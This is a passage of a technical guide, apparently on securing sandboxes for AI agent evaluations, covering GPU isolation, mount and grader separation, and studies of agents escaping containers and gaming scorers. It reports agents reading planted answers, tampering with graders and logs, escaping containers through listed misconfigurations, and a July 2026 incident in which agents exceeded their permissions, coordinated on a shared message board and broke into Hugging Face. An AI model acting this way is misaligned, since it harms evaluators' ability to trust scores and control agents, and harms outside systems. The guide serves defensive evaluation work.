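gVisor forwards GPU requests to the host's driver instead of handling them itself. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, it forwards only requests on a fixed list, and this adds very little overhead. The host's kernel keeps most of its protection, but a flaw in the driver's handling of a permitted request remains exposed. Evaluators therefore have to keep the driver up to date, while staying within the versions that gVisor supports.

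gVisor also warns that GPU support may not work on Kubernetes outside Google's cloud. Hawk runs on Amazon's Kubernetes service, which may be why it doesn't offer this option.

With GPU passthrough, a microVM controls a physical GPU directly and runs the driver in its own kernel, which can protect the host from driver flaws too. Passthrough relies on the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can access. According to shayon.dev, Cloud Hypervisor and QEMU support passthrough, but Firecracker omits it by design.

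Kata Containers maintains a passthrough setup for NVIDIA GPUs and tests it automatically. The main drawback is that all of a machine's GPUs must go to a single virtual machine, as NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers* explains. On a machine with eight GPUs, a task that needs one leaves the other seven idle. If a suite had 40 such tasks of an hour each, ordinary containers could run eight at a time and finish in five hours, while Kata would need 40 hours on the same machine. Machines with one GPU each avoid this waste.

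The host also can't have NVIDIA's driver installed, so evaluators have to reserve the machine for virtual machines. The setup in Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* has a similar limit, since the host can't use the GPU for anything else, including its own display. Evaluators also have to rebuild a bundle of driver files after each Docker Sandboxes upgrade.

For routine training tasks, gVisor is a good choice where it supports the GPU and driver. If an evaluation asks a model to attack systems and needs a GPU, passthrough on a dedicated machine is safer. When neither option is available, an ordinary container with METR's compensating limits is a reasonable fallback for training tasks.

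With any runtime, the task should get only the GPUs it needs. `--gpus all` grants every GPU on the machine, while `--gpus device=0` grants only the first. Docker can also add a GPU through a device description file that follows the CDI standard. These files can also mount host directories in the container, set environment variables and run programs during setup, so a reviewer should read the file as well as the option that refers to it.

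### A short check for reviewers

The capability mask would reveal privileged mode, but not a mounted socket or a shared host network. A reviewer can check for all of these from the host while the sandbox is running. Here `SANDBOX` stands for the container's name:

```text
docker inspect --format 'privileged={{.HostConfig.Privileged}} pid={{.HostConfig.PidMode}} network={{.HostConfig.NetworkMode}} ipc={{.HostConfig.IpcMode}} uts={{.HostConfig.UTSMode}} userns={{.HostConfig.UsernsMode}}' SANDBOX
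docker inspect --format '{{json .Mounts}}' SANDBOX
docker inspect --format '{{json .HostConfig.Devices}} {{json .HostConfig.DeviceRequests}} {{json .HostConfig.DeviceCgroupRules}}' SANDBOX
```

For a sandbox with no network, mounts or added devices, the output should look like this:

```text
privileged=false pid= network=none ipc=private uts= userns=
[]
[] null null
```

If the first line shows `privileged=true`, or `host` for any other setting, the permission profile needs to give a written reason. The second line lists mounts, which a reviewer should check for `docker.sock` and for directories that contain it, such as `/run`, `/var/run` or the whole host file system. The sockets of other container software, such as containerd, are just as dangerous. Searching the launch command for `docker.sock` can miss the socket, because Docker's `--use-api-socket` option mounts it without naming the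 file.

The third line lists devices, and `[]` and `null` both mean none. A GPU normally appears in the second of its three lists.

These commands don't show whether the Docker service accepts requests over a network. The following command, also run on the host, lists any network ports on which the service is listening, and should normally print nothing:

```text
sudo ss -ltnp | grep dockerd
```

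On Kubernetes, a reviewer can search the pod's full configuration:

```text
kubectl get pod SANDBOX -o yaml | grep -E 'privileged: true|hostPID: true|hostNetwork: true|hostIPC: true|hostPath:|volumeDevices:|nvidia.com/'
```

Any output needs an explanation. `hostPath` mounts a host file or directory, which may be or contain a socket, and `volumeDevices` exposes a raw disk. A match for `nvidia.com/` is normal for a GPU task.

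A platform can also refuse these settings automatically. At both of Hawk's levels, the cluster normally rejects pods that are privileged, mount host directories or share the host's namespaces. Kubernetes checks each pod request when it arrives, so the check still applies if a task's code bypasses the harness and contacts Kubernetes directly.

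## Mounting files and protecting the grader

Most tasks don't need a host mount, because the harness can copy files into and out of the container. Mounts are mainly useful for files too large to copy.

### Five ways to get files in and out

Besides copying, evaluators can use a bind mount or a *managed volume*, which is storage that Docker or Kubernetes creates outside the container.

| Method | What it exposes | When to use it |
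|---|---|---|
| Copy into the image | a private copy for each container | starting files and packages that every run needs |
| Copy through the harness | only the files the harness sends, when it sends them | results, hidden tests, inputs that differ between runs |
| Managed volume | the volume's contents, including anything left by earlier runs | scratch space, or files that two containers have to share |
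| Read-only bind mount | everything the agent's user may read in one host directory | datasets and model weights too large to copy |
| Writable bind mount | the same files, which the agent can also change or delete | rarely, for outputs too large to copy |

Copying files into the image is a good default, but task authors often copy too much. If a task's folder holds the hidden tests and the reference solution, a build file that copies the whole folder puts them in the image. A `.dockerignore` file can exclude them. Keeping the agent's files in their own folder and copying only that folder is safer, because secrets added elsewhere later stay out of the image.

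A volume can remain after its container is removed, so if two runs use the same named volume, the second agent may find the first agent's solution there. The harness should create a new volume for each run and delete it afterwards. Hawk lets a task request a volume only by name and path. It rejects more detailed volume descriptions, which METR lists among the settings that could let a task access things outside the container.

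Files in a bind mount can change during a run. If a colleague updates a shared dataset while 50 sandboxes are using it, some agents will work on the old version and some on the new one. Mounting a directory that nobody edits, with a version number in its name, avoids this.

When an agent has to edit a directory that is too large to copy, Anthropic suggests an overlay file system, which saves the agent's changes in a separate layer and leaves the original files unchanged. The evaluator can then inspect the changes before applying or discarding them.

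### What a read-only mount protects

A read-only mount stops processes in the container from changing, deleting or adding files through that mount. It doesn't stop them from reading the files or sending commands through a mounted Docker socket. This protection also depends on the other restrictions, since an agent with the SYS_ADMIN capability can make the mount writable again.

A host directory can also contain other mounts. Suppose `/srv/datasets/reviews` is on the host's main disk and a second disk is mounted at `/srv/datasets/reviews/cache`. A bind mount of `reviews` normally includes `cache`. On Linux kernels older than 5.12, making the bind mount read-only doesn't make `cache` read-only, so the agent may be able to write to it.

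Since version 25, Docker makes the inner mounts read-only too where the kernel supports it, and otherwise leaves them writable without an error. This command makes Docker refuse to start the container instead:

```text
docker run --mount type=bind,src=/srv/datasets/reviews,dst=/data,readonly,bind-recursive=readonly,bind-propagation=rprivate task-image
```

Docker accepts `bind-recursive=readonly` only with the `rprivate` setting, which keeps later mounts on the host from appearing in the container. In Kubernetes, `readOnly: true` makes only the top mount read-only unless the configuration also sets `recursiveReadOnly: Enabled`.

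The shorter option `-v /srv/datasets/reviews:/data:ro` also creates a read-only mount, but if the host path is mistyped, Docker creates an empty directory at the mistyped path and mounts it. The agent then finds no data and fails, which looks like poor performance by the agent. With `--mount`, Docker reports the missing path.

The `docker inspect` command shows `"RW":false` for a read-only mount but doesn't list the mounts inside it. To see those, an evaluator can run this command in the container:

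```text
awk '$5 ~ "^/data(/|$)" {print $5, $6}' /proc/self/mountinfo
```

The output below shows a writable directory inside a read-only one:

```text
/data ro,relatime
/data/cache rw,relatime
```

Trying to create a file is a useful second check. On a read-only mount, `touch /data/test` fails with "read-only file system". If the error is "permission denied", the mount is writable and only the directory's permissions stopped the agent's user, so root might succeed.

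### Why many tasks fail on a read-only root file system

Docker's `--read-only` option applies the same restriction to the container's own file system. The agent can then write only to the places that the evaluator provides, usually `/tmp` and the working directory:

```text
docker run --rm --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:exec,size=500m \
  --mount type=volume,dst=/workspace \
  task-image
```

The `--tmpfs` option creates a temporary file system in memory. Docker blocks programs from running there by default, so a task that compiles and runs a program in `/tmp` needs the `exec` option. Files in `/tmp` also count towards the container's memory limit, so an agent that fills all 500 megabytes leaves its programs with 500 megabytes less to use.

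The working directory in this example is a volume because a temporary file system would hide any files that the image already has there. Docker copies those files into a new volume when the container starts. With `--rm`, it deletes the volume along with the container. Kubernetes doesn't copy the files, so the harness or a start-up script has to do it.

Besides package managers, many ordinary programs write outside these two directories. Databases and web servers keep data and process IDs under `/var`, and command-line tools store settings in the user's home directory. METR notes that even `pip install` fails on Hawk without scratch space at `/tmp` and the working directory. Hawk's strict level leaves the root filesystem writable because most tasks aren't built for a read-only one.

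The option also doesn't work on a standard Hawk installation, because the scratch volumes need a type of storage that Hawk doesn't install. Sandboxes that request these volumes don't start until an operator adds that storage.

A read-only root filesystem adds fairly little protection for the host if the harness deletes the container after one run. It mainly protects programs inside the container, such as the Python installation that will run the hidden tests. Evaluators who grade in the same container have a good reason to use it, at least for tasks that need no system changes. If they grade in a separate container, fixing a large suite to work with a read-only root is probably not worth the effort.

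### Reading as a permission

A permission profile should specify what the agent may read as well as what it may change. Anthropic warns that even a read-only code directory can expose credentials, and its list of common places to check includes `.env` files, saved git passwords, cloud and Kubernetes credentials, package registry tokens and private keys. Copying only the source files the task needs avoids exposing most of these.

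A project's commit history can contain the answer to a task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the commit history. The image for a bug-fixing task should therefore contain no commits later than the one where the agent starts.

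An agent can also learn a lot from files and settings that people don't usually consider secret. In AISI's OpenClaw test, the agent identified the institute's name and its operator's full name, and it used hardware identifiers and version strings to identify the cloud provider and the specific hardware. It also read its own configuration files and worked out how an internal proxy routed and authenticated requests to models.

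AISI then added a proxy to hide its internal addresses, so the agent saw only dummy keys and substitute addresses. The agent bypassed the proxy, connected directly to other services, and found AISI's domain name in their certificates.

Internet access makes these leaks worse. AISI points out that an agent could include what it has learned in requests to outside services, because of a prompt injection or through its own reasoning.

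Evaluators can do a simpler version of this test themselves. Running `env` as the agent's user shows the environment variables, while `/etc/resolv.conf` and `/etc/hosts` show network names. `/proc/self/mountinfo` can reveal the host path of a bind mount, so a directory called `/home/jane.smith/evals` could expose who set up the run. Neutral account and directory names are an easy way to avoid this. A sandbox can't easily hide everything, so evaluators should hide credentials and answers first.

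*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measures how often agents read answers left in the sandbox. For each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, the researchers put the reference solution and tests in a folder called `admin` and used monitoring software to record every access to the files. They ran five models on every task, with the normal instructions and with four different warnings.

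With the normal instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general warning not to use unintended solutions reduced the rate to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.0% for GLM-5.2, but Gemini's rate rose to 59.8%. When the prompt explicitly prohibited reading the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the files, while Gemini still did so in 16.3% of runs. In one GLM-5.2 run under the same rule, the agent ran the solution and test scripts, then reasoned that the rule covered only reading them.

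Not every agent counted in the rates with normal instructions was deliberately cheating. A file in the folder explained what the solutions and tests were for but didn't tell agents to stay out. In one run, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them, though the score would still have been misleading. Half of the agents that opened the files after the general warning did so in the first quarter of the run, so opening them wasn't only a last resort after honest attempts had failed.

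### How many graders agents could alter

In 2025, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reported implementation flaws in more than half of the agent benchmarks it assessed. One was SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by ddkang, reports that SWE-Lancer stored its test files where an agent could overwrite them and pass every test.

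In 2026, Wang and colleagues audited ten popular benchmarks with BenchJack, an automated system that looks for ways to get a high score without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws and got nearly perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task. In four of the ten, one of the main flaws was that the agent and the grader shared an environment.

SWE-bench Verified had a related flaw. Its harness restores the official test files before grading but leaves other files that the agent created. These can include a configuration file that the test program loads automatically and that changes the reported results, so protecting only the test files is not enough.

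The researchers then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all of the original attacks, but when BenchJack searched again, only four repairs had reduced the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues conclude that when an agent and its grader share an environment, the design has to change because patching the code can't restore the boundary between them. On the four benchmarks with better designs, three rounds of repairs reduced the share of vulnerable tasks to under 10%, and to zero on two of them.

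A well-designed benchmark can still contain vulnerable graders. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) reports that agents could bypass more than 15% of the graders in one benchmark that its researchers had reviewed, and collects 331 tasks with confirmed weaknesses. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. Models asked to cheat succeeded on 409 of them, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, they succeeded on 47 of 89 tasks.

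These two results aren't independent, because both are based on the same 3,632 recorded attacks. Both results also include graders that an agent could satisfy with a fake result without altering anything, which file permissions can't prevent.

These audits were all deliberate searches for weaknesses, so they don't show how often agents exploit them in ordinary runs. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched logs from its own evaluations and found solutions obtained by cheating in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The agents that cheated on SWE-bench Verified had looked up or installed newer versions of the code, which a sandbox without network access would have prevented.

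Other tasks produce much higher rates. In *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), agents worked on three machine learning tasks in a workspace that also contained the program that calculated their score. They tried to tamper with that program in about half of the runs. The rate probably depends on the task and the model as much as on the permissions, so a low rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

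### Three ways to keep tests and answers from the agent

**A separate service** keeps the tests in a container of their own. METR recommends this for scorers, reference solutions and hidden tests, with the container's network turned off:

```yaml
services:
  default:
    image: date-task:1.0
    command: sleep infinity
  scorer:
    image: date-scorer:1.0
    command: sleep infinity
    network_mode: none
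```

The agent's commands run in the `default` container. As METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains, the `scorer` container stays offline even if the agent's container has internet access, and the two can't contact each other. The harness can still run commands and copy files in both, because it reaches them through Kubernetes instead of the sandbox's network. It copies the agent's work from `default` to `scorer` and runs the tests there. The two containers must not share a volume that holds the tests.

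**Copying the tests in late** requires only one container. The harness adds the test files after the agent has stopped. This keeps the agent from reading them during the run, but the tests still run with whatever the agent has left behind, such as altered packages or a background process. The harness should at least stop all the agent's processes before adding them.

In the earlier date-parsing task, for example, the agent's user owns the virtual environment, which includes the test program. An agent that altered the test program could pass the hidden tests without seeing them.

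**Grading in a fresh container** avoids this. The tests, packages and test program all come from an image that the agent has never been able to write to:

1. Stop the agent's processes.
2. Copy out only the files that the task lists as its outputs. Reject links and unexpectedly large files.
3. Start the grader's image with no network and no host mounts.
4. Copy the outputs in and run the tests, with the agent's program under a separate ordinary user.
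5. Read the result from a place where the agent's program can't write.

Files in a memory-based file system disappear when the container stops, so the harness has to collect them while the container is still running.

The list of output files to copy to the grader matters as much as the new container. *AcademiClaw* (2026), a benchmark of tasks set by students, takes snapshots of the file system before and after each run and sends the grader only the files that the agent created or changed. This saves writing a list, but it would also send the grader any test program that the agent had altered. Zeng and colleagues found a similar problem in a task to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy package. Their first version copied the agent's whole working directory into a fresh container, where the agent's test files could replace the genuine ones. The first step of the repair was to copy only the file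 that contained the fix.

A list can also be too short, since another correct solution might change a file that isn't on it. Zeng and colleagues therefore rejected any repair that made a known correct solution fail, or that left a model unable to solve the task from its original instructions. Task authors can run the same checks on their output lists.

The researchers measured how much separation helps on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They compared the original tasks with versions graded in a separate sandbox, and with versions in which a model had also repaired weaknesses in the graders. The table shows how often attacking models got full credit by cheating.

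| Attacking model | Could it read the grader's code? | Original | Separate grading | Separate grading and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | no | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | 23.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | yes | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 83.3% | 78.4% | 40.2% |

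Separate grading more than halved the success rate of two of the models when they couldn't see the grader's code. It made little difference when they could see it, because a model that can read a weak test can produce an output that satisfies it. Anyone can download a public benchmark's tests, so for those benchmarks the lower half of the table may be closer to the real risk.

Honest success rates stayed within about two percentage points of the original. But the researchers had chosen tasks that a model could still solve after the separation, so the result doesn't show how many tasks separation would break.

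Some tasks are hard to grade from copied files. In the web service example, the grader has to query a running application. If the query is sent from the web container, the agent could replace the program that sends it, because the agent is root there. The harness can instead start a clean container on the private network after the agent has stopped, and send the query from that container.

Many Python tests load the agent's code into their own process, where it can interfere with them even in a fresh container. Running that code in a separate process and comparing only its outputs is safer, though it means rewriting the tests.

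In *RewardHackingAgents*, locking the scoring program eliminated tampering but made runs a median of 25 to 31% longer. The lock didn't stop agents from reading the held-out test data. Preventing that required a separate restriction.

*BenchShield* (2026) points out that benchmark frameworks usually leave the boundary between agent and grader implicit in the way each task is packaged. A permission profile can make the boundary explicit by listing the output files, where the tests are stored and when the tests enter a container the agent has used. A reviewer can then check the configuration against the list.

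### When host programs trust the agent's files

A writable host folder can be dangerous even if it contains nothing valuable. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026), which presents research by the security company Pillar, reports seven ways to get around the sandboxes of the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file that it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded that file.

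Project folders are risky in this way because many of their files control other programs. An editor may choose which commands to run based on a folder's settings, and a version control program may start helpers named in the folder's configuration. Developers' tools often do this automatically when somebody opens the folder. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent can therefore do damage through anything it can write that the host later trusts.

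The vendors fixed five of the seven flaws. Google rated the other two, both in Antigravity, as hard to exploit and didn't patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Fixes to these products don't protect an evaluator's own scripts, which may trust an agent's files in the same way.

An evaluation server usually runs fewer automatic tools than a developer's laptop, so the risk is probably lower. But a researcher may open the results folder in an editor, or a later evaluation may load its settings from that folder. Loading a model saved in some common formats can also run code, so the harness in the GPU example should test the trained model in a sandbox or require a format that stores only numbers.

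If a task needs a writable bind mount, the harness should create an empty directory for that run and mount nothing else as writable. Host programs should treat the directory's contents as untrusted data. They shouldn't load settings from it, run programs in it or follow links out of it. Anyone who wants to browse the agent's project should open a copy in another sandbox.

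## What tests with agents show about permissive and hardened containers

Researchers have put agents in containers with known weaknesses and counted how often the agents escaped. The results clearly show which settings fail, but it is much harder to show that a correct configuration prevents escapes.

### SandboxEscapeBench

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* presents SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks built by researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford. In each task, the model works in a deliberately weakened container and has to read a file on the host. The host is a virtual machine that serves as a second sandbox, and the harness runs outside both.

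The agent has a command line, network access and, in most tasks, root inside the container. The prompt tells it that it is in a container and has to get out, but doesn't name the weakness. An escape counts only if the agent submits the exact string stored in the file. Each model attempted every task five times and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per run.

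A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, based on how long a professional familiar with container escapes would need. Two other experts rated the tasks independently and largely agreed.

| Difficulty | What is wrong with the container | Time for a professional |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | privileged mode; a mounted Docker socket; a writable mount of the host's `/etc` | under 10 minutes |
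| 2 | SYS_ADMIN; the host's process list combined with SYS_PTRACE; a Kubernetes account that can create pods | 10 to 30 minutes |
| 3 | SYS_MODULE; DAC_READ_SEARCH; two outdated versions of runc; three old kernel flaws | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
| 4 | two old flaws in Kubernetes | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
| 5 | an old flaw in a container runtime; two old kernel flaws | 1 to 2 hours |

In the first results, the large models escaped reliably at difficulties 1 and 2. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 14 of 35 runs (40%) at difficulty 3, and no model escaped at difficulty 4 or 5. Across all 18 tasks, GPT-5 escaped in 50% of runs and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. Small models often did nearly as well as large ones on the simplest misconfigurations but fell behind on the rest.

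All the weaknesses at difficulties 1 and 2, and the two capabilities at difficulty 3, are permissions that somebody granted, so a correct permission profile would remove eight of the 18 weaknesses without any software update. It would also help with one of the two kernel flaws at difficulty 5, which the agent exploits through NET_RAW, a capability that Docker grants by default. The other nine weaknesses need patched software.

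Many of the attempts cost about a dollar each. Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The researchers warn that finding no escapes at one budget doesn't rule out a weakness.

The researchers confirmed this within about two months of publication, when they tested several newer models with 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original budget. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts, including those at difficulties 4 and 5. Both the model and the budget had changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Evaluators can't treat a weakness as safe just because an expert would need two hours to exploit it.

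Mythos Preview still failed in 14 runs. In all 14, the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the agent's attack had crashed it. Some crashes took down the whole virtual machine. If the container had been running directly on a shared host, such a crash would have ended every other evaluation there.

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that exposed Docker sockets and privileged containers easily arise in improvised harnesses and quickly built prototypes. Models also found four unintended ways to escape while the paper's benchmark was being developed. Two used default login credentials for the virtual machine, and two used kernel flaws other than the planted one.

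Every container in SandboxEscapeBench has a weakness and a tested solution, so a score of 100% means that a model can find and exploit such weaknesses. It doesn't show whether a model could escape a correctly configured container, or how much harder that would be. Testing this requires containers with no known weakness.

### Escape's ladder of eleven containers

The security company Escape included two such containers in an experiment it published on 8 December 2026 in a sponsored Help Net Security article, *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door*. Its researchers asked agents to read a file on the host and gave them its path. Of the eleven containers, nine had a misconfiguration, one was a hardened ordinary container, and one was the same hardened container under gVisor.

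All four models came from Anthropic. The prompt said truthfully that the exercise was authorised and that reaching the file meant leaving the container, but it didn't say how to get out or which container the agent was in. Each of the 63 runs had a budget of $2. The file held a new random string for each run, so an agent couldn't succeed by guessing or remembering an earlier answer.

| Container | Who escaped |
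|---|---|
| the five easiest: privileged mode, a Docker socket with the `docker` command, the same socket without it, a shared process list, a disk device | all four models |
| three subtler misconfigurations | Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5, but not Haiku |
| a ninth misconfiguration, tested separately | Opus 5.5 only |
| hardened ordinary container | none |
| hardened container under gVisor | none |

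Haiku escaped each of the five easiest containers on its first attempt, in under four minutes and for less than 30 cents. Sonnet 5 took less than a minute for each. Haiku's total bill was still more than twice Sonnet's, because it kept running up costs on containers it couldn't solve.

Escape's experiment is small, and the company sells security services. But every container got the same prompt, so the difference in results between the misconfigured and hardened containers is hard to explain by anything except their configuration. The two hardened containers held equally well, so the results don't show how much gVisor adds.

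### What zero escapes in twelve runs rules out

Judging from the totals, the two hardened containers appear to have had six runs each, or 12 together. Opus 5 went through ten of the containers three times. If the other three models went through them once each, that makes six passes and 60 runs, and the separate tests of the ninth container account for the remaining three runs.

Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of escaping in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no escapes in 12 runs is (1 − *p*)¹². The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce no escapes only 5% of the time:

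(1 − p)¹² = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

**An escape rate of up to 22% is therefore still compatible with Escape's result.** The same formula gives the limit for other numbers of runs:

| Runs with no escape | Highest escape rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

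The first two rows also apply to Escape's experiment. Each hardened container on its own had six runs. Opus 5.5, the only model to escape from the ninth container, had only two runs on the hardened pair. Haiku's two runs add little evidence, because it had already failed on easier containers.

These limits matter because evaluators run the same sandbox many times. An escape rate of 1% would not show up in most small tests, but it would produce about ten escapes in 1,000 runs.

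Repeating a test with a weak attacker doesn't show whether a stronger one could escape. An upper limit on the escape rate, calculated from failed runs, applies only to the models, prompt and budget tested. Attempts limited to $2 each may never find a flaw that takes $200 of work to find. In SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5 failed in 25 runs on the five tasks at difficulties 4 and 5, which would have put the upper limit at 11%. Mythos Preview later solved all five tasks.

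The kernel may also have unknown flaws. Escape cites one that had been in Linux for about nine years before the Chinese technology company Tencent found it with the help of AI. On four of the five Linux distributions that Tencent tested, ordinary users could reach the flawed code only because a device file was open to everyone. Withholding a device can therefore protect a host from a flaw nobody has found yet.

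### Siren: whether agents leave without being asked

In both of these experiments, researchers told the agent to escape. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had also left a sandbox "helpfully", to finish ordinary work. An evaluation called Siren measures how often this happens by giving agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). Anthropic now runs Siren on new models before release.

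The Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes Siren, Anthropic's honeypot system, as having 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The sandboxes include Docker containers, gVisor containers and virtual machines, and each runs inside a hardened outer sandbox. The bait outside the flawed sandbox may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The instructions can add pressure, for example by making the task urgent, but they never ask the agent to leave the sandbox or authorise it to use anything outside.

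Anthropic counts reaching outside separately from misuse, which means using what is there without a reasonable basis for thinking it is allowed. The Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Anthropic hasn't fully explained why the newer models do better, though it thinks training on respecting boundaries may have helped.

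The first of these rates matters more to someone configuring a sandbox. Misuse has become rare because the models changed, and an evaluator who tests another company's model, or an early version of a new one, can't count on the same restraint. Even an agent that only explores outside the sandbox can come across answers or credentials. The scenarios are designed to tempt agents, so neither rate estimates how often agents leave a sandbox in ordinary evaluations.

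Anthropic then added text to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. The added text described the type of sandbox and its limits, and told the agent to stop and report if it lacked a permission. This reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. For the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

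The researchers also gave agents a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox and used Anthropic's auto mode, which checks each command against the user's intentions before it runs. With all three measures, misuse fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. Anthropic stresses that these measures don't replace correct configuration and patching.

The wording of the rules probably matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises evaluators to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. The advice followed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in another organisation's evaluation environment gave them access. Anthropic thinks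 the false statement may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real.

Stating the rules takes almost no effort, so evaluators should do it in every task except those that measure whether a model oversteps unstated limits. But agents can break stated rules. In the Terminal-Bench experiment with planted answers, a direct prohibition didn't stop every agent from opening the files.

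### The July 2026 incident: a permitted package service

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which carried out much of the activity.

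The containers weren't supposed to have unrestricted internet access. According to its incident report, OpenAI let the agents install software through its own copy of Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes this service as the only way the agents were allowed to reach outside the network.

The trouble started in May, during training, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open. It tried to get the files through the package service and failed, but the attempt left a file there. Four days later, an agent in a similar position left a note in the service asking others to upload a missing protein database. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the service worked as a message board.

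The agents needed no security flaw for this. OpenAI had given them all the same credential for the service, and the credential let them write to it as well as download from it. What followed did involve flaws in the service:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the package service |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights over the service |
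| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the evaluation, but the on-call team advises that it doesn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents makes the service unavailable, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume, with the shared credential removed from new work |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board using the names of directories, and reach the internet again |
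| 9 July | Two agents separately gain root on the virtual machine around their sandbox |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it with the break-in |

On 9 July, the second agent had already left its container and had root on the virtual machine, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it when it tried to reach the internet. It was then able to get out only through the package service, which its permission profile allowed.

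For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board between 7 and 13 July, according to a summary of the investigation by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

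noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives METR's other main figures. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, 700 of them took part in the attack, and 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. Evaluators therefore need logs that agents can't write to, such as those of a proxy outside the sandbox.

Stricter container settings wouldn't have prevented the message board. An ordinary user with no capabilities, devices or host mounts can still send requests to a service that the network rules allow. The isolation between sandboxes failed without anyone breaking out of a container, because all the sandboxes could write to the same place.

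A profile that lists "package service only" under network should also state where the service itself can connect, whether agents can write to it, and which other sandboxes share it. Installing the packages in the image, as in the date-parsing example, avoids these questions. If a task must download packages, each run should get its own read-only credential, and the service should hold a fixed set of packages and have no internet connection. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, concluded that evaluators must assume "any accessible resource will be found and used".

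Agents can also use services that people rarely think of as permissions. According to Green, OpenAI paused some training in September 2026 after an agent used DNS, the system that looks up internet names, to communicate with an outside chatbot. Many containers can look up names even when other connections fail.

### Testing for actions that should fail

Evaluators can find many of these problems before an agent does. The incidents Anthropic reported began with an open internet connection, which a single request from inside the sandbox would have revealed. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every cybersecurity evaluation.

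The script below tries eight things that the date-parsing task's profile forbids. The harness should run it as the agent's user, the same way it runs the agent's commands. `OUTSIDE_HOST` is the name of any website the sandbox shouldn't reach, and `/grader` stands for wherever the tests are stored.

```sh
#!/bin/sh
: "${OUTSIDE_HOST:?set this first}"
try() {
  label=$1
  shift
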